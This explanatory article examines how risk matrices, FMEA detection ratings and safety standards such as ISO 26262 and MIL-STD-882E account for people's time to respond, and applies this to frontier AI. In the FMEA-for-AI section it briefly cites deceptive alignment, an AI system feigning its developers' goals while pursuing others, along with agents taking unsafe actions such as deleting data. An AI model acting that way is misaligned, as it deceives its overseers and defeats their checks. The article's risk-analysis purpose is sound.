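# Adding time-to-respond to severity and likelihood in AI risk matrices

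## What does a severity-and-likelihood matrix leave out?

A risk matrix is a grid that ranks dangers by a severity category and a likelihood category. Severity is how much harm a danger would do, and likelihood is how often, or with what probability, people expect it to happen. Hospitals, aviation authorities and governments use these grids to decide which dangers deserve attention first. The grid reflects the definition of risk in Guide 51, published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies the same definition to AI.

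Neither severity nor likelihood measures how much time people have to respond. A danger that gives people three weeks to notice it and step in can fall in the same cell as one that does all its damage before anyone can respond. Time-to-respond distinguishes the two by comparing the time people have with the time they need to find out and act. Parts of engineering and security planning already measure it in some form. It is less clear whether AI risk frameworks give it too little weight.

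### How people fill in a matrix

A common form of the matrix has five rows and five columns. The instructions in ELFT's *Appendix 6 Risk Grading Matrix* (2022), meant for staff of a public health-care trust in East London, are typical. An assessor describes the risk by its effect on an objective, picks a consequence score from a table of descriptions and a likelihood score from another table, and then multiplies the two. The product determines the level of management that must deal with the risk.

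Another trust's version, RDaSH's *Appendix 10 Risk Matrix* (2023), sorts the products into bands: 1 to 3 is low risk, 4 to 6 moderate, 8 to 12 high and 15 to 25 extreme. A mishap with a consequence score of 4 that staff consider "possible" (a likelihood of 3) scores 12 and counts as high. If staff later consider it "likely" (a likelihood of 4), it scores 16 and counts as extreme. The scores are ranks rather than quantities, so the product is only a rough guide to the size of a risk.

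The US Federal Aviation Administration's grid for airport projects, in *Order 5200.11 Chg 2* (2013), assigns a risk level directly to each combination of severity and likelihood instead of multiplying the two. A "remote" chance of "major" harm is medium risk, while a remote chance of "hazardous" harm, one column over, is high risk. A project with a high initial rating cannot go ahead as it stands.

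The FAA's general rules, *Order 8040.4C*, use five severity categories and seven likelihood categories and attach duties to each cell. Staff must reduce, track and monitor the risk from a danger in a red cell, and only the highest managers of a division may accept that risk. Staff may leave a danger in a yellow cell as it is if they keep tracking it. A danger in a green cell needs only a written record. Moving a danger by one cell can therefore change whether anyone spends money on it and who has to sign for it.

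### Two dangers in one cell

Two entries in the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published in July 2026, show what a severity-and-likelihood matrix leaves out. The register covers dangers that could affect the whole country. According to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, officials rate each danger by its "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version excluding very unlikely extremes. Likelihood is the chance of that scenario occurring within five years, or within two for malicious acts such as terrorism.

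The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) placed seven risks in the cell for significant impact and a likelihood of 5 to 25%, including "outbreak of emerging infectious disease" and "digital resilience failure". Significant impact meant 201 to 1,000 deaths or an economic cost in the billions of pounds.

An outbreak of a disease such as Ebola unfolds over weeks. An infected person takes between two and 21 days to fall ill, and each round of infection gives health workers another chance to trace and isolate contacts. Finding the first cases may be the hard part, since some of these diseases are difficult to recognize or diagnose quickly, according to the Cabinet Office's *Outbreak of an emerging infectious disease*. But a response that begins in the third week can still prevent much of the harm.

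Defence Online (2026) reported that the digital entry draws on lessons from the July 2024 outage caused by the security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike had sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software, and according to Cybersecurity Dive, it withdrew the update after 78 minutes. The withdrawal did not fix computers that had already downloaded the update and were restarting in an endless loop. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million devices were affected.

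A disease outbreak and a faulty software update can occupy the same cell of the grid but call for different preparations. Laboratories and contact tracers help after an outbreak has begun, whereas a faulty update leaves so little time to respond that most of the protection has to be in place beforehand, for instance by sending each update to a small group of computers first.

British planners use more than the grid. The 2025 edition describes the capabilities responders would need for each danger, and its impact scores reflect how long the harm lasts. The UK government also keeps "chronic" risks off the matrix. These are long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life, and the government's examples include climate change and the evolving impact of AI. Officials clearly know that speed matters, but they deal with it separately, and the ranking does not reflect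 it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* advises against using a matrix as the only technique for complex or high-consequence issues.

A better defense of the matrix is that the likelihood score already accounts for time. The FAA ties likelihood to an effect of a particular severity, and its assessors take existing controls into account where appropriate. If alarms and crews usually stop a fire before anyone dies, the assessor should enter a lower likelihood for deaths. This is correct, but a reader can't tell from the matrix cell how the assessor arrived at that likelihood.

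Suppose danger A has a 10% chance of starting in a given year, and nobody can stop it once it starts. Danger B has a 50% chance of starting, but responders fail to stop it only 20% of the time. Each has a 10% chance of ending in disaster. If better monitoring halves the responders' failure rate, B's chance of disaster falls to 5% and A's stays at 10%. If a budget cut instead raises the failure rate to 80%, B's chance rises to 40%, and its old position on the matrix is wrong until someone redoes the assessment. However, if the likelihood score already allows for the response, adding a separate score for time would count the response twice.

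### The timeline of a response

Four terms describe the timing that the matrix leaves out. Onset is the moment a harmful course of events begins, whether or not anyone has noticed. Detection time runs from onset until someone able to act knows of it. Reaction time runs from detection until the response takes effect, including the time to decide. The irreversibility window, or the window, runs from onset until people can no longer prevent the harm or undo it without unacceptable losses.

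The basic condition for a response to come in time is

detection time + reaction time < window.

Dividing the window by the sum on the left gives the response margin. Below 1, the response comes too late.

Suppose a clinic's vaccine freezer fails at midnight and the stock will spoil at six in the morning. Midnight is the onset, and the window is six hours. An alarm alerts the nurse on call at half past twelve, so the detection time is half an hour. The nurse decides what to do, drives in and has the stock in a working freezer by half past two, so the reaction time is two hours. The full response takes two and a half hours, and dividing the six-hour window by that gives a margin of 2.4. Without the alarm, staff discover the failure when they arrive at eight, two hours after the stock has spoiled. The failure and the value of the vaccines are the same in both cases, and the staff would need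 only half an hour to move the stock, but it is lost because detection took eight hours instead of half an hour.

The table sets these two cases beside a fast danger and a slow one, all with illustrative figures.

| Danger | Window | Detection time | Reaction time | Response margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezer failure, with alarm | 6 hours | 0.5 hours | 2 hours | 2.4 |
| Freezer failure, no alarm | 6 hours | 8 hours | 0.5 hours | 0.71 |
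| Pan fire, cook at the stove | 3 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 3.0 |
| Fuel tank leaking toward a well | 24 months | 36 months | 6 months | 0.57 |

The pan fire is by far the fastest of these harms but has the best margin, while the leaking tank is the slowest and has the worst. The tank's fuel needs two years to reach the well. Inspectors come only every three years and the leak began just after a visit, so the fuel will get there before the next inspection. Speed alone would therefore make a poor third axis for a risk matrix. The margin is a better candidate because it compares how quickly a harm develops with how quickly people can notice and stop it.

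Finding the end of the window is harder than the table suggests because it depends on the harm. In the CrowdStrike case, a computer that downloaded the faulty file 20 minutes after its release had a 20-minute window for preventing a crash. The response took 78 minutes, so the margin was about 0.26. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), about 99% of the company's Windows sensors, the programs it runs on customers' machines, were online again by July 29, ten days after the update. If the harm is the permanent loss of a computer, the response came in time almost everywhere, but a repair ten days later does not help a flight that could not leave that morning. An analyst therefore has to name the harm before measuring anything. Reasonable people will also differ on what counts as "bearable cost".

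### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Discussions of time and risk often conflate four properties. Speed of onset is how quickly the harm builds up once it has begun. Detectability is how likely people are to notice a fault or harmful act. Controllability is how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm once the hazardous event has begun. Reversibility is how far anyone can repair the harm afterward.

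The speed of onset can differ while the time needed to respond stays the same. For example, a person might be standing at a kitchen sink, with a working shut-off valve in reach, when the pipe underneath starts to leak. The water would take ten hours to ruin the floorboards if the pipe drips and ten minutes if it bursts, but in both cases the person sees the water and closes the valve within a minute.

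If the valve is rusted solid, the same burst, in equally plain view, ruins the floor whatever anyone does, so controllability is lost. If the pipe is also hidden behind a panel, only detectability changes, because the leak is harder to notice but nobody could have stopped it anyway. Reversibility depends on what is lying on the floor. A soaked rug dries out, but a box of family letters can't be recovered, even though the same water reached it at the same speed.

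*AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating how AI agents handle risk, distinguishes technical reversibility (whether the data can be restored) from practical reversibility (whether anyone can undo the real-world consequences). An agent that emails a password to the wrong person may be able to delete the message, but it cannot make the recipient forget the password.

Each property affects the response margin, but none is equivalent to it. Faster onset shortens the window and greater reversibility lengthens it. Detectability is only loosely connected to detection time. A crack that inspectors are certain to find at the annual check is highly detectable, but it can go unseen for most of a year. Controllability depends partly on time and partly on whether any effective action exists. With the rusted valve, no response ever takes effect, so the reaction time is infinite and the margin is zero.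 Even a margin well above 1 means only that a response can arrive in time, not that it will work.

### Why the question arises for frontier AI

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the acquisition of biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems among the dangers such models could pose. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Developers usually set these thresholds in a frontier safety policy, which is a developer's published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models.

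Koessler and colleagues found that companies had mostly written their thresholds in terms of capabilities a model must not have unless further safety measures are in place. They recommended using risk thresholds to help set these capability thresholds. Their example of a risk threshold is a limit on how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals use it to cause a given amount of economic damage. In keeping with their definition of risk, the limit includes a likelihood and a severity, but it doesn't account for how much time defenders would have to react.

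Leaving out time-to-respond could matter a good deal for AI. The UK government warns that AI can automate the launching of cyberattacks and make them faster, even though it classifies AI as a whole as a slow, chronic risk. A faster attack leaves less time to respond, but the hours people need to meet, decide and send out a fix do not automatically decrease.

Other AI dangers are more like the leaking fuel tank. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so the window for withdrawing it closes at about the time the first outsider saves a copy. If the developer learns months later that the model has a dangerous ability, the margin for a recall is close to zero, even if nobody has yet used that ability to do harm. It may still be possible to strengthen the defenses of likely targets, and that response has its own window.

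## How does failure mode analysis score detection, and what is wrong with its formula?

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a long-established engineering method, adds a detection rating to severity and likelihood. A team lists the ways each part of a product, or each step of a process, could fail, works out what each failure would cause, and decides which failures to deal with first.

*75 Years of FMEAs* (Barsalou, 2024) found that writers disagree about who invented failure mode analysis and when. ECRI's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2019) traces it from a 1949 US military manual to NASA's Apollo missions and then to Ford, which adopted it amid safety concerns about its Pinto car.

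The military version did not score detection. Under the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), contractors ranked each failure by severity and probability, in effect placing it on a risk matrix. They also noted how an operator or maintenance crew could discover the failure and what an operator could do to cancel or soften its effect. This information is relevant to whether a response would work, but it did not affect the ranking.

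Carmakers made detection a numerical score. Chrysler, Ford and General Motors shared a manual from 1993, which the standard SAE J1739 soon replaced (Carlson, McCullen and Miller, 1995, *Why SAE J1739?*). Two industry bodies, AIAG in the United States and VDA in Germany, published the current handbook in 2019. Other industries have an international standard, IEC 60812, last revised in 2018. The 1980 military standard excluded software, but SAE International's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026) covers it.

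### Three ratings and their product

In the common form of FMEA, the team gives each failure three ratings from 1 to 10. Severity (S) is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence (O) is how often the cause is likely to arise. Detection (D) runs in the direction a newcomer might not expect: 1 means that existing checks will almost certainly catch the fault, and 10 means that they will almost certainly miss it. The product is the risk priority number, or RPN:

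RPN = S × O × D

It ranges from 1 to 1,000, and the team starts with the highest numbers.

Suppose a factory makes camping stoves, and a badly seated seal can leak gas near the flame. The team rates severity 9, because a leak could burn someone badly, and occurrence 4. Workers check only a few stoves from each batch, so they would miss most bad seals, and the team rates detection 8. The RPN is 9 × 4 × 8 = 288. The factory then adds a final pressure test for every stove and rejects any that leak. The detection rating improves to 2, and the RPN falls to 72. Bad seals are as common and leaks as dangerous as before, but fewer bad stoves leave the factory.

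The detection rating therefore measures whether a check stops the fault on its way to the user. IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)* defines it as how likely someone is to catch the failure "before reaching the end user". Nothing in the stove's 72 depends on what happens after that. One model might leak slowly, with a strong smell, and give a camper ten minutes to turn off the gas, while another might flare up within two seconds. If the possible burns are equally bad and the factory test is equally good, both score 72. (The camper's chance of avoiding the burn is controllability, which some safety standards rate separately.)

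Some teams define detectability in a way that comes closer to measuring timing. *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign*, which concerns tissue samples sent to pathologists during surgery, defines it as the likelihood that staff could identify a failure before it reached the next step or caused harm. This definition sets a deadline, but it treats a mistake caught a second before the deadline the same as one caught an hour before, although only the earlier catch leaves staff time to respond.

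The 2019 handbook also has a supplement, which AIAG (2019) announced as a new chapter on monitoring and system response. It deals with faults that arise during driving, and its monitoring rating depends on whether the car or the driver detects the fault in time to respond. The ordinary detection rating still covers tests and inspections before delivery.

### Why multiplying the ratings goes wrong

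The three ratings are only ranks, like the scores in a health trust's risk matrix, but multiplying them treats a severity of 8 as twice as bad as a severity of 4. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective".

The ranking of faults can depend on which numbers a team uses to label its levels. Suppose fault A is rated 8 for severity and 3 and 3 on the other two scales, while fault B is rated 4 for severity and 4 and 5 on the others. B ranks first, by 80 to 72. If the team had labeled its ten severity levels 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100, the levels would have kept their order and descriptions, but A would have ranked first, by 576 to 320. In *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes*, Franceschini and Galetto (2001) objected to this arbitrary conversion of verbal scales into numbers and proposed a way of ranking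 failures without it. OpenRegulatory (2025), which writes for makers of medical devices, advises never multiplying "probability numbers" that do not lie between 0 and 1.

Multiplication works with real quantities. Suppose the factory makes 100,000 stoves a year and 100 have bad seals. Spot checks catch 20 of those, so 80 reach customers. The new test catches 98, so only two do. The number of dangerous stoves sold falls by a factor of 40, whereas the RPN fell by a factor of four.

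Multiplying the ratings also discards information. The 1,000 combinations of the three ratings give only 120 different products, as an article in the trade magazine Quality Digest points out. These products are unevenly spaced, with only 17 above 500 and none between 900 and 1,000. The stove's score of 72 can come from 24 combinations. One is a severity of 1, an occurrence of 9 and a detection of 8, which might describe a common, barely visible scratch.

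Quality Digest (2020) gives a starker example of two faults with the same RPN, 240. One, with ratings of 10, 8 and 3, can kill a customer, though inspectors catch nearly all cases. The other, with ratings of 3, 8 and 10, is a minor annoyance that inspectors nearly always miss. Carmakers knew about this problem and had a rule that any fault with a severity of 9 or 10 needed attention, whatever its RPN. The rule helps with the deadliest faults but doesn't cover those with a severity of 8.

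Such ties occur in real analyses. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, studied the Radiation Planning Assistant, software that uses AI to outline organs and plan radiotherapy. One failure, staff not fully understanding their procedures or training, scored 9 × 8 × 1 = 72. Another, importing an older draft of a treatment plan, scored 6 × 2 × 6 = 72. Both fell well below the team's high-risk threshold of 125. The experts considered the first problem very severe and very common, but it scored low only because they were confident that someone would notice it.

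Cut-offs like 125 have little justification. *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, another hospital analysis, used a cut-off of 100, partly to keep the number of failures to follow up manageable. That is a reasonable way to plan a team's work, but it doesn't show that failures scoring below 100 are safe.

### Cox's results on risk matrices

Some of these faults are common to ranking grids in general. In a 2008 mathematical study of risk matrices, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of dangers, for example less than 10%. A matrix can give the same rating to dangers of very different sizes and can rate the smaller of two dangers higher.

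The matrix performs worst when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more harmful dangers are rarer. A random ranking can then be more accurate than the matrix, according to the blog Eight to Late's (2009) account of Cox's proof.

Suppose a grid with two rows and two columns divides both likelihood and severity at 0.5, on scales from 0 to 1. Dangers that are low on both are green, and dangers that are high on only one are yellow. Danger A has a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35, so its expected harm is 0.14 and its cell is green. Danger B has a likelihood of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05, so its expected harm is 0.035, but its cell is yellow. The grid ranks B above A, although A's expected harm is four times as large. If likelihood and severity add up to 0.75 for every danger on the list, the grid ranks every green-yellow pair in the wrong order, whereas random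 ordering would get about half of them right.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Cox, as quoted by Wolters Kluwer, wrote that matrices can be very useful when the correlation is positive, but that negative correlation "may be common in practice". Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu tested this concern on data about infections from tainted blood, where the correlation is negative. They confirmed that the problem exists but found that its practical extent was limited in that case, and they advised using matrices to inform decisions rather than abandoning them.

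The RPN adds a third rank, which creates another way for correlations between ranks to make the score misleading. Organizations have good reason to put their best checks where a failure would be deadliest, so high severity ratings will often come with low detection ratings. Among the ten highest-scoring failures in the radiotherapy study, the three with a severity of 9 had detection ratings of 2, 2 and 1. This is weak evidence, because failures selected for a high product of the ranks would tend to show this pattern anyway. The same problem applies to any formula that multiplies in a rank for detection or speed, including NVIDIA's for AI risk.

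### The Action Priority table

The AIAG and VDA handbook (2019) replaced the product with a table that assigns each of the 1,000 combinations a High, Medium or Low "Action Priority". Severity has the most weight, then occurrence, then detection. According to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number*, a team must change the design or process or improve its controls when the rating is High, and should do so when it is Medium.

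Here is how the faults above rate under the two methods. The handbook's table is meant for cars, so applying it to stoves and radiotherapy is only an illustration.

| Fault | S | O | D | RPN | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove seal, spot checks | 9 | 4 | 8 | 288 | High |
| Stove seal, every stove tested | 9 | 4 | 2 | 72 | High |
| Deadly fault, mostly caught | 10 | 8 | 3 | 240 | High |
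| Minor fault, mostly missed | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 | Medium |
| Radiotherapy staff misunderstand training | 9 | 8 | 1 | 72 | High |
| Older draft of radiotherapy plan imported | 6 | 2 | 6 | 72 | Low |

Both ties disappear, and the more severe fault ranks higher in each case. But the new leak test, which removed nearly all the dangerous stoves from sale in the example, does not change the priority. To lower it, the factory would need a near-perfect test or fewer bad seals. Detection has more influence when a severe fault is rare. For example, with a severity of 9 and an occurrence of 2, the priority is Low if detection is 2 and High if detection is 8.

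The table also has critics. Richard Harpster, an FMEA practitioner commenting on Barsalou's article, argued that AIAG had adopted a flawed German method instead of merging the American and German ones, and that the method served to sell software. The claim about motives is hard to assess, and a committee member he quotes defended the German side's reliance on software as a fact the Americans had to accept. A clearer limitation is that the table's three categories are even coarser than the formula's 120 possible products. The table avoids false arithmetic, but someone still had to decide where to set each boundary.

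Adoption is uneven. SAE International (2021) brought Action Priority into its own standard, while hospital teams were still multiplying the three ratings in 2026.

### What happens when people apply FMEA to AI

Several groups have applied the three ratings to AI with little change. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) keeps the RPN and divides the development of machine-learning models into eleven steps, from requesting data to analyzing feedback. One failure it lists is slow data collection, which can leave a model trained on data from the wrong season. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) introduced new criteria for all three ratings because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous for machine learning.

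*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* gives its ratings in words instead of numbers. Its example is deceptive alignment, in which an AI system learns to appear to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. The paper rates severity as catastrophic, occurrence as low but non-zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low. These ratings describe the worry fairly, but they don't show whether the developers would have an hour or a year to act if they did notice the deception.

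Medical AI often fails silently. Ranjith (2026) says in *Applying FMEA to AI-Augmented Medical Devices* that detection ratings for such devices typically fall between 6 and 10, depending on monitoring, feedback from clinicians and fallback procedures. In one of Ranjith's examples, a model's performance drops from 94% to 87% over six months without setting off an alert. A manager who saw a rating of 9 would know that such a decline is hard to spot, but not how long it would affect patients before anyone noticed.

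Detection ratings can also be little more than opinions. Nair and colleagues had language models suggest failures for the radiotherapy software and rate them. The models' detection ratings averaged 5.4, while human experts' ratings of the same 79 failures averaged 2.8. The models also rated severity higher, and their average RPN was 110, compared with 36 for the experts.

One way to check such opinions is to plant errors. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, gave five medical physicists 20 plans from a prototype of the same software, including five plans with wrong settings. The reviewers caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions. Two physicists did not check the safety margin around the tumor and missed every margin error. The other three caught every margin error but also flagged between 37% and 87% of the correct plans. Five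 reviewers from one institution are a small sample, but the result shows false alarms, which a detection rating does not record.

In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) designed a way to sort failures in AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. They replaced the detection rating with "scope/exposure", which covers how much of the system a failure affects and how long its effects last. However, their test used only severity because they lacked the deployment data to estimate the other factors. It sent 243 of 10,453 findings to human investigators.

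Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, come closest to separating detection from time. Their version of FMEA lists the signals that could reveal each kind of failure and the controls that could limit it, with no ratings from 1 to 10. For example, an AI agent's unsafe action might show up as an attempt to use a password or delete data, and the controls include requiring confirmation and being able to undo the action. For systems in use, they recommend measuring how long it takes to detect and contain a failure, and what share of unsafe actions the controls intercept before those actions affect anything outside the system. The first measure is a duration, so people can compare it directly with the time available.

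## How do safety standards rate a person's chance of avoiding harm?

Several safety standards rate a person's chance of avoiding harm, such as a worker pulling a hand away from a blade or a driver steering out of a skid. This rating is called controllability, or avoidance among machine builders. FMEA's ordinary detection rating instead covers checks made before a product reaches its user. The controllability rating helps determine how reliable a protective system has to be, so an engineer who overrates people's reflexes may end up with a weaker safeguard.

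### Avoidance in machinery standards

ISO 12100 is the basic international standard for designing safe machines. It uses Guide 51's definition of risk and divides the probability of harm into three parts: people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the "technical and human possibilities" for avoiding or limiting the harm. Avoidance is therefore part of likelihood, not a separate axis, which keeps designers from counting a worker's chance of escape twice.

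In a draft revision, ISO (2025) lists factors that affect a person's chance of avoiding harm, including whether the person is skilled, whether harm can come "suddenly", "quickly" or "slowly", whether people are aware of the risk, and whether they have the reflexes, agility and room to escape. The older list in Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022) uses the same three speeds but doesn't specify how many seconds separate "suddenly" from "quickly".

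ISO also limits how far designers may rely on people. Designers must account for training and protective equipment being less reliable than proven technical measures, and they may not rely on a worker's skill in place of a guard or a safer design where one is practicable.

Many machines need an automatic safeguard, such as a sensor that stops a blade when someone opens a door. ISO 13849-1 sets out how reliable the safeguard must be. The designer makes three either-or choices, one of which is whether avoiding harm is "possible under specific conditions" (P1) or "scarcely possible" (P2). The choices determine the required performance level, from a, the least demanding, to e.

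| Injury | Exposure to the hazard | Level if avoidance is possible (P1) | Level if avoidance is scarcely possible (P2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight, normally reversible | Seldom or brief | a | b |
| Slight, normally reversible | Frequent or long | b | c |
| Serious or fatal | Seldom or brief | c | d |
| Serious or fatal | Frequent or long | d | e |

Changing P1 to P2 always raises the requirement by one level, which is a large step at the top of the scale. According to *Machine Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (Lundteigen, 2026), a safeguard at level d must fail dangerously less than once per million hours on average, and one at level e less than once per 10 million hours.

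The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 added a method for choosing between P1 and P2, which Pilz's *EN ISO 13849-1* describes. The designer grades five factors from A (best) to C (worst), though two of them have no C grade. The factors are who uses the machine, how fast the dangerous part moves, whether people can physically get out of the way, whether they can recognize the hazard, and how complex the work is. The rating is P2 if there is at least one C or at least three Bs. Otherwise, the designer may choose either rating if there are two Bs, and the rating is P1 if there are fewer.

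A fast-moving part gets a C, so high speed alone is enough for P2, even if the operator is experienced and has plenty of room. The method is more lenient about recognizing the hazard and physically avoiding it, which each get an A if they are possible in at least 50% of cases. If both chances are exactly 50% and independent, a worker who has to notice the danger and then move would get clear only one time in four, yet the hazard could still count as avoidable.

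IEC 62061, which machine builders may use instead, gives avoidance 1 point if it is probable, 3 if it is rarely possible and 5 if it is impossible. The designer adds these points to the scores for exposure and for the probability of the hazardous event, each of which is at most 5. A matrix combines the total with the severity to give a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 3. As with performance levels, a higher SIL requires a more reliable safeguard.

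Lundteigen applies both standards to a circular saw whose operator occasionally opens a door to remove metal shavings. Contact with the blade could kill the operator or sever an arm. Under ISO 13849-1, Lundteigen chooses P1 because the blade is clearly visible and the operator has room to get away, which leads to level d. Under IEC 62061, Lundteigen rates avoidance as "rarely" possible, which adds 3 points to the 4 for exposure and 3 for probability. The total of 10 means SIL 2 at the highest severity. SIL 2 and level d permit the same range of failure rates.

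If escape were rated impossible, the total would rise to 12 and the requirement to SIL 3. Under the other standard, a P2 rating would likewise raise the result to level e. If escape were rated "probable", the total would fall to 8, but the requirement would stay at SIL 2, because the points make a difference only when the total crosses a boundary. The standard that uses P1 and P2 rates the saw blade as avoidable, while the other rates it as rarely avoidable, because P1 has to include everything from a slim chance of escape to a good one.

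### Controllability in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 covers the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. Analysts imagine a malfunction in a particular driving situation, such as sudden braking on a highway, and rate it in three ways. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 (incredibly unlikely) to E4 (high probability) and concerns how often a vehicle is in the situation, not how often the part fails. Controllability has four classes, whose names Automotive IQ's *Car safety* lists. The standard's guidance attaches these shares of people to them:

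| Class | Name | Drivers or other road users able to avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No percentage given |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% or more, but less than 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

"Uncontrollable" is a misleading name for much of the last class, C3, which includes faults that 85% of drivers would survive unharmed as well as faults that nobody could survive.

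The three ratings together give an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D. ASIL D brings the strictest requirements. Below ASIL A is QM, for "quality management", which means that a carmaker's normal quality procedures are enough. A rating of zero on any of the three scales also removes the need for an ASIL. The standard's table has 36 cells for the other ratings, but the result depends only on the sum of the class numbers, so a shorter version gives the same answers:

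| Severity plus exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (S3 and E4) | B | C | D |
| 6 (for example, S3 and E3) | A | B | C |
| 5 (for example, S3 and E2) | QM | A | B |
| 4 (for example, S3 and E1) | QM | QM | A |
| 3 or less | QM | QM | QM |

A power-steering fault might turn the wheel without the driver's input at highway speed. A crash could be fatal (S3), and cars spend a good deal of time on highways (E4). Those two ratings stay the same however hard the motor pulls, so the required ASIL depends on how many drivers can hold their lane. If the pull is weak enough that 99.5% can, the fault is C1 and the steering system needs ASIL B. If the pull is stronger and 95% can, the fault is C2 and the system needs ASIL C. If only half can, the fault is C3 and the system needs ASIL D.

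The level affects the whole development process. According to EE World Online's *What are ASILs and how do they work*, it determines how thoroughly developers should test the software, and statistical calculations of hardware failure apply only to ASIL B, C and D. Random hardware failures that defeat a safety goal should occur less than once per 10 million hours for ASIL C and less than once per 100 million hours for ASIL D.

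Adding ratings works better here than multiplying them does in FMEA, because adding one point roughly corresponds to multiplying a probability by ten, as with logarithms. Up to 1% of drivers fail to avoid harm at C1, up to 10% at C2, and more than 10% at C3. The upper exposure classes are also about a factor of ten apart when analysts base them on driving time: less than 1% of it for E2, 1 to 10% for E3, and more than 10% for E4.

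In the steering example, a failure once in 10 million hours that 5% of drivers can't control would harm someone about once in 200 million hours. A failure once in 100 million hours that half of drivers can't control would cause harm equally often. Because the second fault is harder to control, its hardware has to be ten times as reliable. This tradeoff isn't exact across the whole table, since ASIL B and C have the same target for hardware failures.

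The controllability rating in ISO 26262 doesn't show why a driver would fail to avoid harm. A driver might lose control because the car leaves the lane within half a second, or because the steering wheel is too heavy to hold however long the driver has. Both faults could be rated C3, the least controllable class. An earlier warning might help with the first, but the second needs a limit on the steering motor's force. ISO 26262 covers timing separately, through measured limits such as the fault tolerant time interval.

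### Software control categories in MIL-STD-882E

The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, accounts for time more directly, but only for software. It rates other hazards by severity and probability. According to a passage quoted by LDRA, a maker of software testing tools, software is usually written for one application, so engineers cannot estimate its reliability as they would for hardware. The standard therefore replaces probability with the software's degree of control over dangerous equipment.

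Software is "autonomous" (category 1) if it controls such equipment and no person or other system can detect a problem and intervene before the mishap. It is "semi-autonomous" (category 2) if an independent safety mechanism has time to intervene, or if the software displays information that an operator must act on immediately. For example, a program that opens a fuel valve on a ship would be in category 1 if the fuel reached a hot engine at once, but in category 2 if a separate pressure switch had time to close the valve.

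Category 3 software ("redundant fault tolerant") issues commands that a person or another system must complete, and several independent safeguards cover each hazard. Category 4 software ("influential") gives operators safety-related information, but they do not have to act on it to avoid a mishap. Category 5 software has no safety impact.

The category and the severity together give a software criticality index, in which 1 demands the most work from developers:

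| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, developers have to analyze the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. Index 2 requires all of this except the code analysis.

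Having time to intervene moves a critical hazard from index 1 to index 2 but leaves a catastrophic one at 1. This is defensible as a rule about how much effort to put into checking software, because developers of software that could kill people should probably examine the code even if they expect a safeguard to catch its errors. But the index then can't distinguish catastrophic hazards that leave time to respond from those that don't. The category also records whether there is time, but not how much.

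### How reliable are these ratings?

Engineers must make many assumptions to assign an ASIL, even with the examples in the standard, according to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*. Measuring the percentages for controllability convincingly takes a lot of drivers.

Suppose engineers expose randomly chosen drivers to a fault and every one of them avoids harm. To conclude with 95% confidence that at least a share *p* of all drivers would do so, they need enough drivers, *n*, that

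*p*ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Showing with 95% confidence that at least 90% of drivers can avoid harm, as C2 requires, takes 29 drivers without a single failure, and showing the 99% that C1 requires takes 299. ISO 26262's guidance accepts 20 successes out of 20 as support for a C2 rating, although by the same calculation that result establishes only about 86%. Few companies are likely to test 299 people on every fault, so a C1 rating will usually rest on judgment or on experience with similar faults.

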